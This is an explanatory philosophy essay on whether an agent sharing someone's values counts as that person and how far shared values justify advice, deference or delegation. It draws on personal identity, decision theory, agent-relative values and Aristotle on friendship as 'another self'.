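# Is an agent that shares your values a second self? Identity, shared values and delegation

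## Two questions: who the agent is, and whether to follow it

A second self is an agent whose values are so close to someone's that the two seem, in some sense, to be one. Philosophers have applied the phrase mostly to friends, but it fits copies of a person and idealised advisers equally well. The idea raises two questions. The question of identity is whether an agent with a person's values, but with different abilities or a different material makeup, counts as that person. The question of trust is how far shared values justify someone in taking that agent's advice or letting it decide. People easily confuse the two because nobody seems to need special grounds for following herself, so if the agent counts as the same person, that looks like a reason to trust it.

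### Mara and four possible advisers

Mara must decide whether to sell her house to pay for a clinic in the valley where she grew up. She cares about the health of the people there and, somewhat less, about having a home of her own. She does not know whether the only available site floods. Four agents might be able to advise her.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* describes a thought experiment in which a machine reads the complete physical and mental condition of whoever steps into its "in" box and assembles a perfect copy in its "out" box. If Mara steps in, she and her duplicate wake in boxes that look alike, with the same apparent memories. Each believes for the same reasons that she is the one who walked in, though only one of them is right. When they wake, the duplicate knows exactly what Mara knows.

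Mara also has an old school friend. Over a lifetime the friend has come to care about the same things as Mara and to give them the same relative weight, though she has her own memories and a different profession.

Another possible being is made of inorganic material. It was never a child and remembers nothing of Mara's life, but it cares about exactly what she cares about and knows far more than she does, including about how rivers behave. Such a being could still be a person. Even animalism, the view that human people are biological organisms, allows for wholly inorganic people, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives gods and intelligent robots as examples. Philosophers have disagreed for centuries about whether a change of substance matters to who someone is. As the encyclopedia's *Personal Identity and Ethics* recounts, John Locke held that a person goes wherever her consciousness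 goes, whatever body or soul carries it, while Joseph Butler and Thomas Reid replied that a person must remain the same substance.

The last case is Mara herself, thirty years from now. Suppose she has good evidence that by then she will have lost interest in the valley and its people, and will think the clinic a waste of a good house. Mara cannot talk to this older woman, but she can predict her opinion and ask how much weight it deserves now.

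| | Has Mara's present values | Lacks Mara's present values |
|---|---|---|
| **Same individual as Mara** | Mara tomorrow morning | The later self |
| **Different individual** | The duplicate, the friend, the inorganic being | A passer-by who cares nothing for the valley |

Three of the advisers share Mara's values but are other people, and her later self is still Mara but doesn't share them, so being the same person and having the same values don't guarantee each other. These placements follow the ordinary way of counting people, and some are open to dispute. *The moral self and moral duties* (Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu, 2020) reviews experiments in which participants rated someone who had changed in honesty or empathy as more of a different person than someone who had lost memories. Taken literally, those answers put the later self in the bottom row.

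The table does not include knowledge. Agents in the same cell can differ enormously in what they know, as the duplicate and the inorganic being do.

### One individual, or two that are alike

The rows of the table concern numerical identity, the relation that each thing has only to itself. Where it holds, there is only one individual. Qualitative similarity means sharing properties, and it comes in degrees. In the example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity*, a poodle and a Great Dane are alike in being dogs, and two poodles are more alike still, but however alike the poodles are, they are still two dogs. Everett and colleagues illustrate the distinction with human twins, who may be impossible to tell apart but still need two passports to travel abroad.

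The usual test of whether x and y are one thing or two is Leibniz's Law, which says that if x is identical with y, everything true of x is true of y. People mostly apply it in reverse. If something is true of x and false of y, they are two things. When the machine finishes, one woman is in the "in" box and the other is not, so they are two women, even if their characters match perfectly.

Exact agreement in values is an equivalence relation, as identity is, which may be one source of the confusion between them. Everyone's values match their own. If Mara's values match her friend's, then her friend's match hers, and if her friend's also match the inorganic being's, then so do Mara's. But agreement in values does not satisfy Leibniz's Law, which says that identical things share all their properties, since the friend can share all of Mara's values and be ten centimetres taller.

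An example about income in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how agreement could be mistaken for identity. In a language with no way to distinguish people who earn the same, "has the same income as" behaves exactly as "is identical with" does. The logician W. V. Quine suggested that we could reinterpret such a language as being about income groups rather than people. Someone who describes agents only by their values is in a similar position. Their description treats Mara, her duplicate, her friend and the inorganic being as a single item, but that item is a group of like-minded agents, and Mara is only one of its members.

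In everyday speech, "the same person" can mean either the same individual or the same sort of person, which adds a further difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman called Baffles who loses much of her memory or changes dramatically in character. Her acquaintances may ask whether she is still the same person. They assume that Baffles existed before the change and still exists, and are asking what she has become. An object can also change in quality while remaining the same object, like the pan in the encyclopedia's entry *Identity Over Time* that was cold and is now hot.

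Lithuanian has separate phrases for the two senses, *tas pats* for numerical sameness and *toks pats* for likeness. According to Everett and colleagues, Berniūnas and Dranseika found that Lithuanian participants were significantly more willing to call someone "the same person" after memory loss when the wording separated the two senses. The psychologists Starmans and Bloom raised a similar objection to the experiments on moral character. They argued that a man who loses his conscience in an accident may seem a different person, but he still owes his debts and doesn't need a new passport. Two pre-registered studies in *One but not the same* support the worry that such judgments may not be about numerical identity. Everett and colleagues are less sure that similarity and numerical identity can be separated so cleanly, and they question whether a strict division is desirable. Still, an unexplained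 "she's not the same person any more" is poor evidence that one individual has ceased to exist and another has replaced her.

The word "self" is even more ambiguous. *Personal Identity and the Self* (Madden, 2024) lists uses in which it means the very thing that one is, one's character or essence, an inner agent, or one's picture of oneself. People also use it picturesquely, to speak of an aspect of a person as if it were somebody in its own right, as in "my 1990s self would have hated this music". "Mara's later self" is picturesque in the same way, so it does not introduce a new woman, although it sounds as if it does.

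Likeness can be evidence of identity without being what identity consists in. A court may rightly conclude from matching fingerprints that the accused is the culprit, but her fingerprints aren't what make her that person, since she would still be the same person if she lost all her fingers. Similarly, a letter full of Mara's characteristic concerns may be good evidence that Mara wrote it, but to say that having those concerns is what makes someone Mara is a much larger claim.

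### What matters in survival

Suppose the technicians are about to painlessly destroy one of the two women, and the survivor will live in Mara's house, keep her friends and carry on with the clinic. What reason would Mara have to prefer to be the survivor?

People ordinarily care about their own future in a way they don't care about anyone else's. Philosophers use "what matters in survival" to mean whatever relation to a future person justifies that concern. Numerical identity is the obvious candidate. On this view, Mara should care in this way about the woman who wakes in her bed tomorrow because that woman will be Mara. Parfit (1971) argued in *Personal Identity* that the relation could be something else.

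His argument uses a case in which surgeons divide a person's brain and house each half in a new body. Both resulting people have the original person's character and apparent memories. People have survived the destruction of half their brains, so the original person would presumably survive if one half were successfully transplanted and the other half were destroyed. If both transplants succeed, the original person has the same relation to each recipient as he would have had to a single one. "How could a double success be a failure?" Parfit asked. But the recipients are two different people, so the original person cannot be numerically identical with both. Parfit concluded that the original person's relation to each recipient contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, whatever we say about identity.

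If that is right, what matters could relate Mara to several future people, and more strongly to some than to others, whereas identity relates each thing to only one thing and either holds or doesn't. Some philosophers reject this separation and defend the importance of identity itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Sosa and Merricks among them.

Parfit provisionally called most of what matters "psychological continuity", which he took to include a causal link. On the usual account, a future person's memories, beliefs and intentions must exist largely because of the earlier person's. Values can match without such a link. The friend's values are like Mara's, but she may have come to them on her own. The duplicate got its values from Mara through the machine, and defenders of psychological continuity disagree about whether such copying is the right kind of cause. So even if an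 adviser turns out not to be Mara, we can still ask whether it stands to her in the relation that matters.

### Values, advice, deference and delegation

The columns of the table concern an agent's values, meaning the things it cares about for their own sake and the weight it gives to each. The philosopher Tenen describes the distinction between valuing something for its own sake and valuing it for the sake of other things as standard, and adds that one can value the same thing in both ways. Mara values a dry site only for the sake of the clinic. She may value the clinic only for the sake of people's health, or she may also have come to value it for its own sake.

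Beliefs about how to get what one values are separate from the values themselves. If the friend knows that the river floods the site every spring, she may oppose the whole plan even though she cares about the same things as Mara, in the same proportions. Two people can also make the same recommendation without sharing anything else. A builder who wants only the contract may tell Mara to go ahead at once. A value twin is a numerically distinct agent whose values match a given person's, so the duplicate, the friend and the inorganic being are all value twins of Mara. What counts as a match depends partly on whether a value can be stated without mentioning its holder ("that the clinic is built") or refers back to her ("that I survive").

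One way Mara could use another agent's judgment is to treat it as advice, which she remains free to weigh and reject. Hobbes, in *Leviathan*, called this counsel and contrasted it with command. Someone who commands gives no reason beyond his own will, while someone who counsels gives reasons based on the hearer's benefit. Hobbes thought nobody can be obliged to follow counsel, because the harm of ignoring it falls on the person who ignores it. But if Mara promises beforehand to do whatever the other agent recommends, the counsel becomes a command.

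Deference means adopting someone else's judgment in place of your own because it is theirs. Mara defers to a forecaster if she cannot see the sky and adopts the forecaster's estimate of a 60 per cent chance of rain because the forecaster gave it. If the forecaster showed her the pressure charts and she worked out the figure from them, she would be taking advice after finding the reasons good, rather than deferring.

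Delegation is letting another agent make a decision. The principal is the person for whom the decision is made and who chooses whether to hand it over. *Local Trust* explains that delegation differs from listening to a recommendation because you must choose whether to let a woman named Alice decide for you before you find out how confident she is of anything. Alice is overconfident when she is 75 per cent confident. In the situation the essay describes, you nevertheless do at least as well in expectation by letting her choose as by choosing yourself, whatever the payoffs. The essay also stresses that real expertise is nearly always limited in scope. A forecaster, for example, is an expert on tomorrow's weather but not on what you should do with your day.

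*Deference done better* proposes that deferring to someone involves preferring to make any decision with their opinions instead of one's own, and summarizes this as "deferring opinions is deferring decisions". The proposal is about what a person would prefer. In practice, she can defer to someone's opinion without delegating the decision, or delegate without deferring. Mara may fully accept a hydrologist's estimate of the flood risk but still decide for herself what to do about her house. She may also let her brother pick the restaurant on his birthday even though she thinks he has poor judgment about food.

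### Why an answer to one question does not settle the other

Mara can ask whether any of her four possible advisers is numerically identical with her. She can also ask whose judgment about the clinic she should follow, and whether to do so by weighing it, deferring to it or handing over the decision.

Even if an agent is Mara, it does not follow that she should do what it recommends. If she expects to have a high fever tonight, she would be wise to arrange today that she cannot sign a deed of sale then, even though the feverish person will still be Mara and may well have all her usual values. She also should not disregard an agent just because it is someone else. She defers to forecasters and doctors, often without knowing what they care about outside their work.

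The inference also fails in the opposite direction. If Mara ought to accept the hydrologist's word about the river, that doesn't make the hydrologist Mara. Hobbes's conditions for a good counsellor likewise don't require him to be the person he advises. The counsellor's ends must not conflict with that person's, which is a weaker demand than having the same ends. He must also have long experience of the business in hand and explain himself clearly. Hobbes did compare a state's counsellors to the memory and thought of a single man, but he noted an important difference. A man gets his experience from the objects he perceives, which have no interests of their own, while counsellors often do.

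The later self makes the two questions harder to separate, because people seem to owe their own future opinions some attention. Hinchman (2012), in *Reflection, Disagreement, and Context*, asks how closely this resembles what they owe to other people who disagree with them. If the resemblance is close, the older woman's low opinion of the clinic deserves about as much weight as a well-placed stranger's. If it is not, it also matters that the opinion will be Mara's own, and identity is then one consideration in deciding whether to trust the older woman, alongside what she knows and what she has stopped caring about.

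Identity can also change what kind of act Mara performs. If her later self is still Mara, then putting off the decision for thirty years is not delegation, because she will make the decision herself. If the duplicate signs the deed of sale this afternoon, a court may have to decide whether she is Mara in order to determine whether her signature is a sale or a forgery. But the court's finding would not affect whether the site floods or whether a clinic there is worth the price of the house.

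## What it takes for two agents to have the same values

The duplicate, the friend and the inorganic being count as value twins of Mara, but people use "the same values" loosely. Two agents can want the same clinic for different reasons, or care about the same things but take different risks to get them. They can also describe what they want in identical words and still compete for it.

### Ends, means and reflection

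The builder who wants only the contract may support the clinic as keenly as Mara does, but they have only a means in common. If a charity offers to run a travelling clinic that would treat more people for less money, Mara will support that instead, while the builder will still want the building. If the friend argued that a bus to the nearest hospital would get more people treated, she and Mara would disagree about means but still share the same final ends.

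Two people can also share values now that they would no longer share after reflection. Mara and her cousin may both want the clinic to serve only families born in the valley, but if they each thought about it for an afternoon, Mara would give up that wish and her cousin would keep it. This leaves open whether someone acting on Mara's behalf should follow her present values or the ones she would hold after reflection.

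### Rankings and attitudes to risk

Two people with the same final ends may rank every possible outcome the same way and still choose differently when they don't know which outcome they will get. Decision theorists describe such choices with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how strongly the agent prefers it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act leads to it. According to expected utility theory, a rational agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

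Suppose two people care only about money. The first has a utility of x for x pounds and the second has a utility of √x. Both prefer more money to less, so they would agree about any choice between definite sums. Now suppose they must choose between 50 pounds for certain and a coin toss that pays 120 pounds on heads and nothing on tails.

| Utility of x pounds | 50 for certain | Even chance of 120 | Choice |
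|---|---|---|---|
| x | 50 | ½ × 120 = 60 | The coin toss |
| √x | √50 ≈ 7.1 | ½ × √120 ≈ 5.5 | The certain 50 |

The second person's utility function flattens as the sums grow. Going from nothing to 50 pounds adds about 7.1 to her utility, but going from 50 to 120 adds only about 3.9, so she prefers a certain 50 pounds to an even chance of 120 or nothing. The coin toss is worth a certain 30 pounds to her and a certain 60 to the first person, so they choose differently whenever the certain sum is between 30 and 60. If the first person let her choose for him, he would lose nothing when the options were definite sums, but she would turn down some gambles that he wanted to take.

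So if values include the weight given to each thing, two agents can rank everything in the same order and still have different values. But requiring their utilities to be the same numbers would be too strict, because the numbers are partly a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a utility function as "unique up to positive affine transformation". This means that if we multiply all of someone's utilities u by the same positive number a, then add the same number b to each, the new function v = au + b represents the same preferences. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in this way. They have different zeros and degree sizes, but they measure the same temperatures.

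Suppose Mara's utility is 10 if she sells the house and the clinic stays open, 6 if she keeps her home and there is no clinic, and 0 if she sells and a flood destroys the clinic. The friend's utilities for these outcomes are 40, 32 and 20, which are Mara's doubled with 20 added, so the two have the same preferences. Each would favour a sale if the clinic had more than a 60 per cent chance of surviving. Someone whose utilities were the square roots of Mara's (about 3.16, 2.45 and 0) would rank the outcomes in the same order but would favour a sale only if that chance were more than about 77 per cent.

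The friend's larger numbers don't show that she cares more than Mara does. Even if she felt everything twice as strongly, in the same proportions, she would make the same choices.

### The same values with different beliefs

Expected utility depends on both probabilities and utilities, which the theory represents with separate functions, so two agents can have the same utility function and different beliefs. Suppose Mara thinks a flood is as likely as not to destroy the clinic, while the friend, who has studied the river records, gives the clinic a 90 per cent chance of surviving. In their shared utility function, keeping the house has a utility of 6. Selling it has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5 by Mara's estimate and 0.9 × 10 = 9 by the friend's. Mara will therefore want to keep the house, while the friend will want her to sell it.

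If the friend shows Mara the records and they come to agree about the river, they will also agree about the sale, although neither has changed what she cares about. The two people with the coin already agree that heads and tails are equally likely, so more information about the coin would not settle their disagreement.

The calculation assumes that the friend gives a utility of 6 to *Mara's* keeping her home. But Mara cares about having a home of her own, and an agent could match her in that respect by caring about having a home of *its* own.

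### Values that refer to their holder

Philosophers call a value agent-relative if its aim refers to its holder, as in "that I survive", and agent-neutral if it doesn't, as in "that the clinic is built". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* traces the distinction to Thomas Nagel, who first drew it for reasons. Suppose I have a reason to phone a friend because the call would make someone happy. I would have just as much reason to phone a stranger if that call would produce as much happiness. The principle behind my reason doesn't mention me, so the reason is agent-neutral. If my reason is instead that the call would make *my friend* happy, the principle does mention me, so the reason is agent-relative.

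Derek Parfit, who introduced the two terms, explained them in terms of aims. An agent-neutral moral theory gives everyone common aims, and an agent-relative theory gives different people different ones. The standard example of an agent-relative theory is egoism, under which each person should promote his own welfare. The standard agent-neutral theory is utilitarianism, under which everyone should promote welfare no matter whose it is. Philosophers disagree about what the distinction properly applies to, as *Normative Reasons and the Agent-neutral/Relative Dichotomy* notes, but Nagel applied it to values as well as reasons and principles.

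We can think of a value as a rule that takes a person and returns an aim. The rule "that I survive" returns the aim that Mara survives when applied to Mara, and the aim that her duplicate survives when applied to her duplicate. The rule "that the clinic is built" returns the same aim for everyone.

Suppose that a thoroughly selfish man, Otto, steps into the copying machine, and that he and his copy both fall ill with a fatal disease. There is one dose of medicine, and half a dose would save nobody. Each man wants "that I live", and if they both wrote down everything they valued, their lists would be identical. But they want different outcomes, because each wants the dose for himself, so they compete. Two copies of someone who cares only about getting the clinic built would instead give the dose to whichever of them was better placed to finish the work. If they were equally well placed, neither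 would mind who got it.

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, imagines two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. Their preferences are the same when stated with pronouns, but differ if we replace "my country" with the name of each country. Selfish copies who each want "everything to me!" likewise disagree about which states of the world are better, because each wants the gain for herself. Armstrong contrasts them with copies who are devoted to a single cause, or to everyone's wellbeing, and whose preferences are the same whether stated with pronouns or names.

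"The same values" can mean that one description, with "I" and "my" left in, fits both agents, or that both agents aim at the same states of the world. Otto and his copy have the same values only in the first sense. Otto's daughter wants her father to live, so she shares his aim but would describe it differently.

Only agreement about which states of the world are better gives someone a reason to delegate. Suppose Otto is too weak to decide who gets the medicine and leaves the decision to his copy. Even if the copy reasons perfectly and knows everything Otto knows, he will take the dose himself, just as Otto would have done in his place. The daughter would give the dose to Otto. A delegate who acts on her own values picks the outcome she ranks highest, so the principal needs her to rank outcomes as he does. If the same description fits both agents' values, they will rank outcomes the same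 way as long as the description contains no "I" or "my", or those words refer to the same thing for both. For example, two copies of a nationalist who live in the same country agree because "my country" refers to the same place for each.

Aristotle understood agreement between citizens in much the same way. In Book 9 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that people are of one mind only when they want "the same thing in the same hands". He gives the example of the *Phoenissae*, a play in which two brothers each want to rule Thebes and the result is faction. By contrast, a city was of one mind when its citizens wanted a man called Pittacus to rule and Pittacus was willing. Pittacus would have said "that I rule" and the others "that he rules", but they all wanted the same outcome. The passage of the *Eudemian Ethics* that appears in *Like-minded people do not fight* (2014) adds that two people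 can agree in this way only if both can get what they desire.

Agent-relative values need not be selfish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Philip Pettit's examples of agent-relative reasons include having promised to do something and the fact that doing it would benefit one's children. Two devoted fathers who each want "my child" to get the last place at the school conflict as much as Otto and his copy do, though neither father wants anything for himself.

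Mara's own values are mixed. She wants the people of the valley to be healthy, which is agent-neutral, and she wants a home of her own, which is not. Suppose the duplicate wakes up believing that she owns the house and thinks, as Mara does, that the clinic has an even chance of surviving. She will compare 5 with 6 and oppose the sale. She then learns that she woke in the "out" box, so the house belongs to Mara and she will have to live somewhere else whatever happens. The sale would no longer take away her home, so she now favours it. Her values, as she would describe them, are still the same as Mara's, and her beliefs about the river haven't changed. Even so, Mara would do badly to let her decide. As far as values go, the inorganic being would be a better delegate if it cares about Mara having a home.

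A selfish person may have trouble relying even on copies of herself that she has planned for. A commenter on the online essay *Where do selfish values come from?* imagines an egoist who is about to be copied. One of the copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other. Before the copying, the egoist hopes that the copy will choose the two units, but the copy is an egoist too, so it takes the one unit for itself. The commenter concludes that the egoist would want to become a different kind of agent before she is copied.

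The example assumes that she cares equally about both of her future copies, which a selfish person might not. Armstrong points out that selfishness has no single clear definition once there are copies or memory loss, and that different definitions lead to different decisions. He notes that it isn't obvious that someone who will lose her memory of Monday before she wakes on Tuesday would give up one chocolate on Monday to have three on Tuesday.

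### Playing the prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Exact copies also make decisions in the same way, so they tend to do the same thing in similar situations. This can look like the effect of shared values. The prisoner's dilemma shows how deciding alike differs from sharing values. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) describes a version in which two people sit apart and each may take a thousand dollars or decline it. Declining earns a person nothing but gives the other person a million. The last column below adds the two sums.

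| Otto | His copy | Otto gets | The copy gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes | Takes | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Takes | Declines | $1,001,000 | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| Declines | Takes | $0 | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Declines | Declines | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |

Whatever the copy does, Otto gets a thousand dollars more by taking the money than by declining it. In game theory terms, taking strictly dominates declining. The same is true for the copy. If both follow this reasoning, they get a thousand dollars each, when they could have had a million each by declining.

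But Otto can be almost certain that his copy will do whatever he does, so the two middle rows are very unlikely. Lewis thought this gave Otto no reason to decline, however alike the two players are. Nothing Otto does can affect whether he gets the million, so by declining he would just give up a thousand dollars.

Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, disagrees. He imagines approaching what looks like a gigantic mirror and finding that it is the other half of a symmetrical universe, where an exact double makes the same movements he does. By throwing a stone, he can ensure that his double throws one too, even though he can't cause the double to do so. Leslie calls this "quasi-causation" and argues that it is as good as causation for ensuring that things happen. On his view, Otto should decline because doing so ensures that his copy declines too.

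Leslie also considers replacing the copy with an actor who watches the player and imitates him. The sums in the table would be the same, and taking the thousand would still look better in each comparison. But it would be foolish, because it would almost certainly make the actor take his. The table alone therefore can't determine the right choice. This doesn't refute Lewis, whose argument also relies on the copy's choice being causally independent of Otto's, because the actor's choice depends on the player's. Leslie and Lewis disagree about whether a dependable match between two choices should count when neither influences the other.

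The disagreement can arise even when the match is loose. Let q be the probability that the other player does the same as Otto, whichever option Otto chooses. If Otto judges each option by what he can expect to receive given that he chooses it, declining is worth q × 1,000,000 dollars and taking is worth 1,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000,000. Declining is worth more when q is above 0.5005. Lewis observed that a very imperfect replica could meet that threshold, and that an ordinary fellow prisoner might too.

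Even if Otto and his copy both decline, they don't want the same outcome. Otto most wants to take the thousand while his copy declines, and the copy most wants the reverse. If Leslie is right, they cooperate because they decide alike.

Suppose instead that the players are Mara and her friend, and that both want all the money to go to the clinic, so only the total matters to them. A player who declines the thousand raises the total from $2,000 to $1,001,000 if the other takes it, and from $1,001,000 to $2,000,000 if the other declines too. The clinic gains $999,000 either way, so Lewis and Leslie would agree that each woman should decline, even if she doesn't know how the other thinks.

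Deciding in the same way can even make a shared aim harder to achieve. Suppose Mara and her duplicate learn that a flood is coming and that two villages need a warning. Each has time to reach only one, and they can't contact each other. If they start from the same place with the same information, they will probably drive to the same village. If each tossed a coin, they would go to different villages only half the time. The friend, who wants the same people to be safe but thinks differently, might well have gone to the other village.

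## The friend as "another self"

Mara's friend wants what Mara wants without being a copy of her. Aristotle had roughly this kind of person in mind when he called a friend "another self" in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He thought that full friendship exists only between good people who love each other for their characters, and that people who are merely useful or pleasant to each other have something that resembles it. His word for friendship, *philia*, can also apply to family members, business partners and one's country, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friendship*.

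### What Aristotle claims

In Book 9, chapter 4 of the Nicomachean Ethics, Aristotle lists the marks by which people recognise a friend. A friend wishes and does the other person good for that person's sake, and wants him to exist and live. He also spends time with him, has the same tastes, and shares his griefs and joys. Aristotle then observes that a good person has all these attitudes towards himself. He wants the same things with his whole soul, and he enjoys his own company because his memories are pleasant and he has almost nothing to regret. Aristotle says that a good person has the same attitudes towards his friend because the friend is another self.

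Millgram (1987), in *Aristotle on Making Other Selves*, reads this "because" as giving an explanation. If "another self" just meant "someone whose good I want for her own sake", then calling a friend another self could not explain why I want her good, just as calling a man a bachelor does not explain why he is unmarried. Something else must make a person another self, and Aristotle's readers disagree about what it is.

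When Aristotle calls a friend "another self", he probably doesn't mean that the two are numerically identical. In the same chapter, he says that nobody would choose to have the whole world if he first had to become someone else. He also calls children their parents' other selves, and explains that they are *other* because they are separate from their parents. The ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius credits him with the more extreme saying that friends are one soul in two bodies, but when Aristotle mentions "a single soul" in Book 9, he is quoting a proverb.

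Chapter 9 asks why a happy person needs friends. Some people thought that she doesn't, because friends supply what we can't get for ourselves and a happy person already has everything good. Aristotle gives several arguments against this view. Kim (2021), in *Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics ix 9 on Why the Happy Person Needs Friends*, divides the longest into 22 numbered claims, which we can shorten as follows:

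1. For human beings, living in the full sense is perceiving or thinking.
2. Living is good and pleasant in itself, above all for a good person.
3. Someone who sees is aware that she sees, and someone who thinks is aware that she thinks. To be aware of either is to be aware that one exists.
4. It is pleasant to be aware of something good in oneself. A good person therefore enjoys being aware of her own existence, and her existence is desirable to her.
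5. A good person stands to her friend as she stands to herself, because the friend is another self.
6. So her friend's existence is desirable to her in the same way as her own, or nearly so.
7. She therefore needs to be aware of her friend's existence too, which she can be if they live together and share conversation and thought.
8. A happy person must have what is desirable for her, or she will lack something. So she needs good friends.

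The first four steps could be true of someone who had never met another person. The friend first appears in step 5, which Aristotle takes from chapter 4 without a new argument. Step 8 also needs qualification, because a person can be happy without many desirable things. Kim suggests that "desirable" here must mean desirable as part of happiness.

In a shorter argument in the same chapter, Aristotle explains what a friend's company might add. Happiness is an activity, and a good person wants to observe good actions that are her own. But people observe their neighbours better than themselves. A good friend's actions are good and also, in some sense, one's own, so a happy person needs friends whose actions she can observe. Aristotle adds that it is hard to keep up an activity alone and easier with others.

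Most commentators think Aristotle argues in this chapter that friends are valuable for their own sake. Kim argues that he presents them as a means to observing one's own life, which nobody can do for long without a partner. One piece of evidence is the phrase "or nearly so" in step 6. If only the friend's goodness mattered, an equally good friend's existence should be exactly as desirable as one's own. Kim doesn't deny that Aristotle also valued friends for themselves, as he valued virtue both for itself and for the sake of happiness.

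### Why an equally good stranger won't do

Suppose a stranger moves to the valley who is as good a person as Mara's friend and has the same values. If the friend is another self because of her character and values, it is not obvious why the stranger couldn't take her place, or why Mara shouldn't drop them both for someone better. Philosophers call this the problem of fungibility. Something is fungible if a relevantly similar thing can replace it without loss, as one ten-pound note can replace another.

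On the most common reading of Aristotle, a friend is another self because the two people are alike in good character. In John Cooper's version, the friend acts as a mirror. People easily deceive themselves about their own characters, so they learn what they are like by looking at someone who resembles them. But the stranger resembles Mara as much as the friend does, so the stranger would make just as good a mirror.

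A defender of this reading might reply that replacing a friend is risky because it takes years to find out whether someone is good. Millgram removes the risk by imagining a "virtuometer", which measures people's virtue by scanning their nervous systems. If likeness in virtue is what matters, a stranger who scored 98.7 could replace a friend. Millgram might agree to build a temple with that stranger, but it would be odd to call the two of them friends. The device could also replace the friend as a mirror, since anyone curious about her own character could take a reading.

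Millgram himself proposes that we partly make our friends. He starts from Aristotle's explanation of why parents love their children and craftsmen love what they make. Everyone loves existing, people exist most fully in what they do, and a product is in a way its maker in action. So makers love their products because they love their own existence. But a parent and child are the same kind of being, while a potter and a pot are not. Millgram uses "procreation" for cases like the parent's, in which someone is causally responsible for another's being and shares that kind of being.

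Friends are not responsible for each other's existence in the way parents are for their children's. But over the years they help each other become and stay good, and Aristotle thinks a good person's virtues are a large part of who she is. According to Millgram, Mara loves her friend because Mara helped make her who she is. Mara doesn't love the virtuous stranger in this way because she had no part in making the stranger who she is. This explanation relies on the history between friends, and it also accounts for why people have few friends, since nobody helps form the characters of very many people.

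Millgram says that people can begin helping each other to be good out of simple goodwill, and that the friendship this produces can lead them to help each other further. This is his reply to the worry that his account is circular because it makes friendship both the result of the help and what motivates it. A harder problem is that his account gives a cause of love rather than a reason for it. It may explain why Mara *doesn't* love the stranger without showing that she would be wrong to make the exchange.

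The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different objection, that Millgram may confuse being causally necessary for someone's virtues with being responsible for them. If the friend became more honest because she saw her own evasions reflected in Mara, who noticed nothing, Mara was necessary for the change but hardly responsible for it. Millgram doesn't accept the view he finds in Aristotle. He thinks it gives self-love too large a role, and that we love things for what they are, not for what we have made of them.

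Kim objects that Millgram's account is only about the past, but a happy person needs a companion for what she will do next. He relies on the last chapter of Book 9, where Aristotle says that good friends become better by acting together and correcting each other, and that each takes an imprint from the other. Kim compares the result to the "chemistry" of a laboratory or a sports team. If a team keeps replacing its players with equally skilled ones, they never learn to play together. In the same way, Mara and her friend have developed a way of doing things that even a very good stranger doesn't know.

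Carreras (2012), in *Aristotle on Other-Selfhood and Reciprocal Shaping*, also thinks that friends shape each other and so come to share a character. He argues that love for a friend is then an extension of self-love, but that it isn't narcissistic and is compatible with loving her for her own sake. This might work because the character that Mara helped to form is also the one her friend really has, so in loving her for it Mara loves her for what she is. But "shared" has to mean "formed together" here, and not just "the same". The stranger might by chance have a character identical to Mara's, and the reading excludes her only because she and Mara didn't form it together.

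The philosopher Alexis Elder takes the phrase "another self" more literally. On her view, a friendship is a whole and the friends are its parts. Some metaphysicians hold that a whole is identical with its parts. Elder uses an account of this sort to argue that friends share an identity through their friendship while remaining distinct from each other. The stranger isn't part of Mara's friendship, so she can't simply enter it.

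This sharing can't mean that each friend is numerically identical with the friendship, because Mara and her friend would then be identical with each other. The more cautious claim is that the two of them together are the friendship. But a theory of parts and wholes doesn't explain why these two people form a whole and Mara and the stranger do not. Here too, the natural explanation seems to be history, because Mara and her friend have spent years talking, acting and making plans together.

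The copying machine helps to show what kind of work it does. Suppose the machine copies Mara's friend, and the original then moves abroad.

| What makes the friend another self | Could the stranger replace her? | Could the copy replace her? |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness in good character | Yes | Yes |
| Mara helped to form her character (Millgram) | No | Perhaps, since Mara indirectly helped to form the copy's character |
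| They have developed a way of acting together (Kim) | Not until they have done the same | Apparently yes |
| They are parts of one friendship (Elder) | No | Not unless the copy becomes part of that friendship |

The copy has the friend's habits and knows how Mara works, so if the friend matters to Mara because of their chemistry, the copy should do equally well. Anyone who thinks Mara would still have lost something must hold that the years she and the friend spent together matter in themselves, not just for their effects.

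For taking advice, the effects may be enough. A friend who knows Mara well can tell when she is frightened of a decision and when she has good reason to hesitate, and so could the copy. But the friend may still be wrong about whether the river will flood, however long they have known each other.

### Concern for friends and for one's own future

Aristotle explains concern for a friend by comparing it with concern for oneself. In "Friends and Future Selves" (1986), which David Brink discusses in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Jennifer Whiting instead explains concern for one's future self by comparing it with concern for a friend. Butler and Reid had objected to John Locke that if a later person is the same as me only in Locke's loose sense, I have no reason to care about her in the special way that I care about my own future. Whiting replies that people already have special concern for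 their friends, who are not identical with them, so such concern doesn't require identity.

Whiting goes further and argues that concern helps to make someone's future her own. Someone who didn't care for another person at all wouldn't be that person's friend. Likewise, Whiting thinks, a person's concern for her later self helps to establish the psychological continuity that makes her present and later selves parts of one life. When Mara saves for her old age, her concern for the old woman is part of what makes that woman Mara, whereas on the usual view Mara saves because the old woman will be her.

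In "Impersonal Friends" (1991), Whiting argues that the best reason to love a friend is her good character, and that one should love one's future self for the same reason. Brink calls this an "outside-in" approach, because it starts with love of others and applies the result to love of self. He has defended an "inside-out" approach, in which a friend's interests become an extension of one's own.

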